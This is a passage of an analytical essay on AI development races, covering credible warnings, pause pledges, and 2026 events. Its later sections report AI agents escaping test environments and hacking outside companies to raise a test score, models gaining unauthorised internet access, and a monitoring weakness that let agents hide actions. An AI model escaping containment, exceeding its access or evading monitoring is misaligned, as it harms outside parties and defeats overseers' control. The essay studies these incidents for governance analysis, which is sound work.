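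Robinson rejects the idea that legal conduct should always be safe from punishment. In one of his examples, a man writes to a violent acquaintance and falsely claims to have the acquaintance's stolen watch. The man hopes to be attacked so that he can kill the acquaintance in self-defence. Sending the letter is legal, but Robinson would be inclined to hold the writer liable for murder, or at least attempted murder, because of what he meant to bring about. On this view, a developer that set out to provoke a race couldn't excuse itself by saying that building AI is legal.

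He objects equally to rules that ignore whether the person was blameless in causing the emergency. If a man paints his house a colour that infuriates his neighbour, and the neighbour attacks him, the man should be able to defend himself. But because he provoked the attack, some self-defence statutes, read literally, would deny him the right to fight back. A laboratory is in much the same position if it publishes a modest result and a nervous competitor responds by doubling its budget.

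### Joining a fight and leaving it

Duress, a defence for people who commit a crime because someone has threatened them, matches parts of an AI race more closely than necessity does. In many states, a defendant loses this defence if he recklessly put himself where threats were likely. Commercial pressure isn't duress in law, but a company that joins a race knowing that its competitors will push it to cut corners has done something similar.

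Robinson thinks this rule, too, can be unfair. A man may knowingly put himself in the power of hostage-takers to help a captive relative. He accepts that they may threaten him, but he doesn't intend to let them force him into a robbery. A company that joined the race to make AI safer could compare itself to this man. The comparison would be more convincing if the company had prepared for the pressure, perhaps by giving outsiders the power to stop a release.

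People who start a fight usually lose the right to claim self-defence, but in many states they can recover it. They have to break off the fight and make sure the other person knows they have done so. (Someone who started it to get an excuse for violence usually can't recover the right at all.)

A developer that helped start a race might similarly regain the right to cite it by slowing down and making sure its rivals knew. In 2022 Anthropic held back its chatbot but did not make sure its rivals knew, and OpenAI reportedly rushed out its own after hearing rumours of Anthropic's. Alder's director could go back to the month 36 date and let Birch's engineers inspect her schedule. If Birch still released early, she would be much more justified in citing its date than she was in month 28.

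## Can a developer's warning be believed while it keeps racing?

A developer that slows down has to make sure its rivals know, which Anthropic didn't do in 2022. Convincing rivals of a danger is harder, because they know the developer would benefit if a false alarm slowed them down. In 2026 the heads of several frontier developers gave unusually grave warnings while their companies kept releasing more powerful systems.

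### Two laboratories with private alarms

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, considers two competing laboratories. Each has a private early warning system of tests that should reveal a danger before it does harm. Each must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Even strong evidence may not lead them to act together, because the laboratory that receives a warning may suspect the sender of exaggerating.

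Some invented numbers show how much suspicion can matter. Suppose Alder and Birch both think there is a 20 percent chance that their next models will be dangerous. Alder's test sounds an alarm 90 percent of the time if the danger is real and 10 percent if it isn't. An honest director at Alder would warn Birch only when the alarm sounds, while a manipulative one would warn Birch regardless of the result.

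If Birch's director is certain that Alder's director is honest, her warning raises his estimate of the danger from 20 percent to 69 percent. If he thinks she is as likely to be manipulative as honest, the warning raises it to only 30 percent. If he would start a safety project only above 50 percent, he has to be about 86 percent sure of her honesty before her warning leads him to start one, so he could fail to act on a true warning even from a rival he mostly trusts.

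The rival can judge the warning much better if he has an equally good test of his own. Suppose he only half trusts Alder's director, so her warning has brought his estimate of the danger to 30 percent. If his own alarm then sounds, his estimate rises to 80 percent, and if it stays silent, it falls to about 5 percent. This fits the paper's finding that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. A manipulative director would also be less likely to bluff if her rival could soon expose her.

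A rival that is close to being able to check the evidence is probably also close to building the same system, so the most credible warnings may come late. Alder could send its evidence earlier and explain how to reproduce it, but that might reveal its methods.

A sincere director might try to make up for this by showing Birch only her most alarming results. The paper finds that such selective disclosure can backfire because it undermines trust in the evidence the laboratories share.

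The other main result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, in which what laboratories do now depends on what they were doing before as well as on the present danger. Laboratories set the level of risk at which they would act too high, because they fear losing their place in the race. For example, each of two laboratories might be willing to run the safety project at a danger of 20 percent if the other did too, but only at 60 percent if it had to go first. If both see a danger of 50 percent while racing, neither starts, because each is waiting for the other, as in an assurance game. They would have continued the project at the same 50 percent if both had already been running it.

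Real developers also hold evidence that their rivals can't see. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed in September 2026, only after inquiries from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test of its abilities. If Google knew in May, other developers went without a useful warning for four months.

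Insiders also disagree about why AI sped up in 2026. In September, Amodei attributed the acceleration primarily to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes the acceleration at OpenAI mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. Each may be right about his own company. But if spending is the main cause across the industry, more of the urgency comes from decisions companies could change.

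### What a warning costs

Outsiders who can't examine the evidence behind a developer's warning can still look at what the developer does in response. They can ask whether a step requires the developer to give something up and whether outsiders can check that it happened. They can also ask whether the step is a conditional commitment, meaning a public promise to slow down or stop if named others do the same, with terms clear enough for others to accept.

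A claim is more believable when the speaker gives something up to make it, because a dishonest speaker can say the same words as easily as an honest one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts a family of games in which a state tries to prove that it would fight if challenged. In the new version, a state may gain overwhelming power through AI, and only that state knows whether it would use the power against a rival. It tries to prove that it wouldn't, so that the rival has no reason to attack first.

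The same reasoning applies to warnings. Suppose Alder's director warns Birch of a danger, and Alder would gain 10 from pulling ahead if Birch slowed down. If the director believes her own warning, Birch's slowdown is worth 25 to her because it makes a catastrophe less likely. She would give up 3 to persuade Birch whether or not she believed the warning, so Birch learns nothing from that sacrifice. She would give up 15 only if she believed it.

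Two of the signals in *Demonstrating Restraint* are especially relevant to AI companies. A sunk cost is one the company pays immediately, whatever happens later, such as the revenue lost by delaying a product. A company ties its hands by arranging to pay only if it breaks its word, for instance by leaving a large deposit with a regulator. A sincere company should prefer to tie its hands, because it doesn't expect to pay.

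Even an expensive signal shows only that the sender believes the warning. Alder's director could give up a fortune because of a faulty test.

### Two promises to stop

In April 2018, long before the race reached its present speed, OpenAI promised in its charter that if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

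As written, this promise would require an enormous sacrifice from OpenAI, and the charter even includes a suggested threshold for acting on it. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival shared its values and how close it was, so a rival could never show that OpenAI owed it help. By January 2026, Amodei thought AI more capable than any human might be only one or two years away. Someone who agreed with him and trusted Anthropic could argue that the promise now applied, yet OpenAI and Anthropic were competing harder than ever.

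OpenAI's more recent statements also fit badly with the clause. In a blog post described in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that they want many companies to succeed rather than one to be the sole winner, and they propose common safety standards for companies that keep competing. The charter instead imagined OpenAI giving up its own attempt when another project was close to finishing.

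Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development of its own models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes the policy as requiring further safeguards as models reach particular levels of capability and risk.

Anthropic's rewritten policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. The news publications Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Semafor's headline, the reason was to avoid slower development.

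The old pledge could have put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because it might have had to stop while others went on. Outsiders could only partly check whether Anthropic was keeping the pledge, since the company tested its own models and judged its own safeguards. The new condition makes a pause least likely when the race is close, which is when developers are under the most pressure to skimp on safety. If two companies with a policy like this one are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither would have to stop.

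The change also shows that a promise is a weak signal if the developer can rewrite it. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since stopping alone could give the lead to a less careful company. But it could have addressed that risk by promising to stop if OpenAI and Google did too. Dropping the pledge instead left rivals with less to respond to.

### A breach, a letter and a resignation

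On 21 July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents had been trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

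Tan had predicted that a warning shot of this kind, a limited disaster that alarms everyone, would do little by itself to end a race. It may persuade developers that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, but it doesn't change what they gain by being first. If each developer trusts itself more than its rivals, a warning shot may even make them speed up. Tan expects real change only if the disaster is severe enough to lead to measures that change the payoffs, such as making developers liable for harm.

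The breach seems to have changed what developers said more than it changed their incentives. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, on 3 September, about six weeks after revealing the breach. But leaders who had been wary of slowing down now discussed it openly, and OpenAI later abandoned a planned release for safety reasons. Tan's prediction has held up fairly well so far, although a few months isn't long enough to rule out a larger effect.

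A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that the number of signatories soon reached 1,224 and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's Anca Dragan (Fortune, 2026).

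The letter was good evidence that worry about AI extended well beyond a few critics, since people from rival companies signed it. But signing required little sacrifice, especially once their employers had endorsed the letter. The signers asked for tools that might be needed to slow down but did not promise to use them.

Leaving probably cost Jacob Coxon more. He was a researcher at Anthropic who resigned in early September and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, and Anthropic went public only two months later. Alberto credits his resignation and the post announcing it with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream, and mentions the suspicion that the resignation was part of an orchestrated campaign.

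Giving up shares makes a campaign seem less likely, though it doesn't rule one out. Outsiders could see that Coxon had left, but that didn't help them check a prediction about human extinction. He also had no race of his own to stop, since an employee who resigns can show that he believes a warning but can't offer rivals terms on his company's behalf.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had changed his mind about the industry's pace because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face showed how badly a group of agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar aims could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

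He thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can act in the world and sometimes deceive people, so he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
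2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step, letting outsiders in, without waiting for anyone else. Outsiders may find embarrassing problems and learn valuable secrets, but letting them in does more than the other steps to help others check a company's promises. Evaluators working at two competing companies could confirm a warning for both without either company giving its evidence to the other.

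The other two steps were closer to invitations. Amodei didn't name a speed that Anthropic would accept if OpenAI and Google did too. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that coordination would give developers more time without sacrificing their commercial advantage. That makes the plan easier to accept, but it also means a company gives up very little by supporting it.

Altman said he agreed and that OpenAI would adopt evaluators as well. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), he also admitted that giving more attention to safety would have a downside, but thought keeping public confidence in American developers was worth it. Alberto reports that Hassabis supported the proposal too. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. ETV Bharat reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary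 and that he pointed out Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security.

Musk replied that Amodei was right. But Outlook India reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead choose not to release new capabilities. One version of the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that a system creates risk only once its developer has deployed it, in which case withholding it would keep everyone safe. That assumption is too optimistic, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. If a company withheld its best systems, rivals would also find it harder to tell whether it had slowed down.

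### What stopped and what didn't

Developers did more than write essays. The table lists the main interruptions that OpenAI and Anthropic announced between July and September. (Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good answers or actions.)

| Developer | What stopped | For how long | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models to prepare them for release | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
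| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the riskier training | Claude had hacked three organisations during tests |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access |
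| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date | Poor results in internal safety tests |

Reports disagree on the date of the incident that led to OpenAI's 11-day pause. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* says the model accessed the internet on 2 September, while other reports date the incident to 20 September. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, which would mean it also began on 20 September.

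Both companies did pause, but they also released powerful models around the same time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it had described its own pauses. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run. On 6 September, Pachocki published an essay calling for "extreme caution", Exame reports.

Rivals didn't visibly slow down when OpenAI paused. During OpenAI's 11-day pause, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. These releases don't show that rivals sped up either, because companies begin work on such models long before announcing them. Eleven days is also too short for a rival to change its plans much, so we can't infer much from the episode about what would happen if a leading developer stopped for a year.

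The pauses did some commercial harm, but it is hard to say how much. According to People Matters, OpenAI later acknowledged that the September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that earlier that month the company had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription because demand for Astra was straining its computers. A company that short of computing power might lose less by pausing if it could use some of the machines left idle to serve customers.

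Outsiders could check only part of what happened. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training offline and had teams of its strongest agents try to break out. The agents found ways to escape from isolated machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October. A competitor that had paused in sympathy might have stayed paused three weeks longer than OpenAI.

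In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Outside evaluators can find problems that a company has missed, but they need to be able to return and check what the company did about them.

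None of the pauses was a conditional commitment that other companies could accept or match. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had better safeguards, and it decided for itself when that was.

### Limits without numbers

Altman told staff at a September meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that in October he took them through three proposals the industry had discussed, and it stressed how difficult it would be to get every frontier developer to agree.

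On 22 November, Pachocki went further and proposed common limits that developers would commit to not crossing until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. For example, they might first have to replace the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Altman endorsed the idea and called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

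The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI reports a logarithm of this number, called cross-entropy loss. Exame gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. A perplexity of 2.7 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.7 equally likely pieces of text. Pachocki expects that new abilities, which he can't identify, may appear when the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2.

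This is a more useful start than a general call for caution, because it gives developers something to measure. But OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its own internal code, so another company couldn't compare its models without using the same sample. Developers can also make a model much more capable after its first stage of training without changing the loss measured at that stage, so a developer could stay within the limit while its systems became more dangerous.

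The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should begin. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 was a forecast about new abilities, not his proposed limit. Exame adds that the essay announced no agreement or change in the company's rules. OpenAI did give something up by publishing its progress on a commercially sensitive measure, but it proposed a kind of conditional commitment without stating the terms.

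Anthropic acted before any such agreement. On 30 November Amodei announced that it would begin pre-training its next frontier model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first and usually the most expensive stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the decision and that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety projects. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

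The delay seems to be the largest sacrifice that either company announced, at least in time, and no emergency forced Anthropic to make it. Embedded evaluators could confirm the new training date, and Amodei says they have begun work. But Anthropic didn't offer to wait longer if OpenAI or Google waited too. It also announced the delay 11 days after its stock market debut raised $81 billion, too late to affect the sale of those shares.

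In the same essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A promise like this doesn't require the company to do anything while it remains optimistic, and outsiders can't observe what would trigger it. It would be more credible if Anthropic said which test results would change its mind.

Amodei also argues that Anthropic's example makes other companies safer. When people choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell its competitors, who he says then usually become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes these requests but thinks Anthropic sets off both a race towards better safety and one towards superintelligence. Since Amodei concedes that a company can influence others from second place, Mowshowitz doubts that leading is worth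 the extra speed.

### Disbelief in Washington and Beijing

People were suspicious of developers' warnings well before the latest ones. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that when a huge established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether those rules would benefit the public or the company. Anthropic gave critics ample reason for suspicion in 2026, when, as Karpf notes, it was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

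Amodei's November proposals partly answer Vance's question. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably ask for weak national rules that overrode stricter state laws, and for protection from lawsuits if it complied. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei instead wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and doesn't want obeying a safety law to shield companies from liability. A rich company could still bear the cost of regulation more easily than a start-up, so the rules might help Anthropic even if he is sincere.

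President Trump rejected a slowdown on different grounds, saying that whoever wins AI wins. A president could put victory first even if every warning was accurate, so more evidence of danger might do little to move Trump unless it also persuaded him that a dangerous win would benefit nobody. He and six technology companies later signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. After the Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections, Congress may press for something stronger.

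Chinese reactions came closest to raising the problem in the early-warning model. Alberto reports that Beijing called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the Global Times saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from governing AI. Amodei is asking China to trust a warning from a rival that would gain from being believed. He also supports limits on China's access to advanced chips and, The Indian Express reports, measures to stop Chinese companies from copying American models.

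A Chinese official might believe the warnings about rogue agents and still distrust the proposed remedy. To convince China that the danger is real, the United States could share test results that Chinese researchers can reproduce, though some of those results might also teach them how to build better models or attack computers. The two governments have taken a small step by agreeing to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. A report of an actual incident would be easier to check than a prediction about superintelligence.

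### Stopping alone and stopping together

Developers' main defence is that no company can safely stop alone. Altman and Brockman argue for common standards partly so that careful developers don't lose out, and in July Axios described the laboratories as being in a prisoner's dilemma. The defence is somewhat persuasive as an argument against a two-year halt.

It is much weaker against a short delay. Amodei says that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind. A six-week delay would use up 12 to 23 percent of the lead over China, but about half of a three-month lead over another American company. Anthropic can therefore accept the delay more easily if its main fear is China than if it is OpenAI. Zuckerberg's answer to Amodei also depended on a delay that Meta had chosen by itself.

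Even where the defence is sound, it doesn't justify refusing to stop jointly with others. A developer that says it would happily slow down if its rivals did can put that offer in writing at very little risk, because it doesn't have to slow down unless they accept.

Suppose Alder's director publicly offered that, for six months, Alder would not train any model beyond a stated score on a shared test, provided that Birch and Cedar publicly agreed to the same limit by 1 March. Evaluators working inside all three companies would report every month. If they found that one company had crossed the limit or shut them out, the others could resume after 30 days. Each company would leave a deposit with a regulator and lose it if the evaluators found that it had cheated.

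Alder gives up almost nothing by making the offer unless the others accept, but it would lose a lot by breaking the agreement. Outsiders could check the agreement, and Birch's director would know exactly what he was being asked to do. If Cedar refused, Alder and Birch would learn something useful about Cedar and could decide whether a shorter delay by just the two of them was still worthwhile.

Writing such an offer is harder for real companies. They don't yet have a shared test that measures danger well, and a Chinese developer would probably not accept evaluators chosen by Americans. Competition law may also prevent companies from agreeing on a pace without the government's help, but it doesn't stop a company from saying what agreement it would support if the government allowed one. OpenAI and Anthropic could each publish a proposed limit, a date and a list of the companies that would have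 to join.

An insincere developer might also publish an offer, with terms that sounded generous but that it expected rivals such as Google or DeepSeek to refuse. Those rivals could expose the bluff by accepting, or by proposing terms that removed its excuse for continuing to race.
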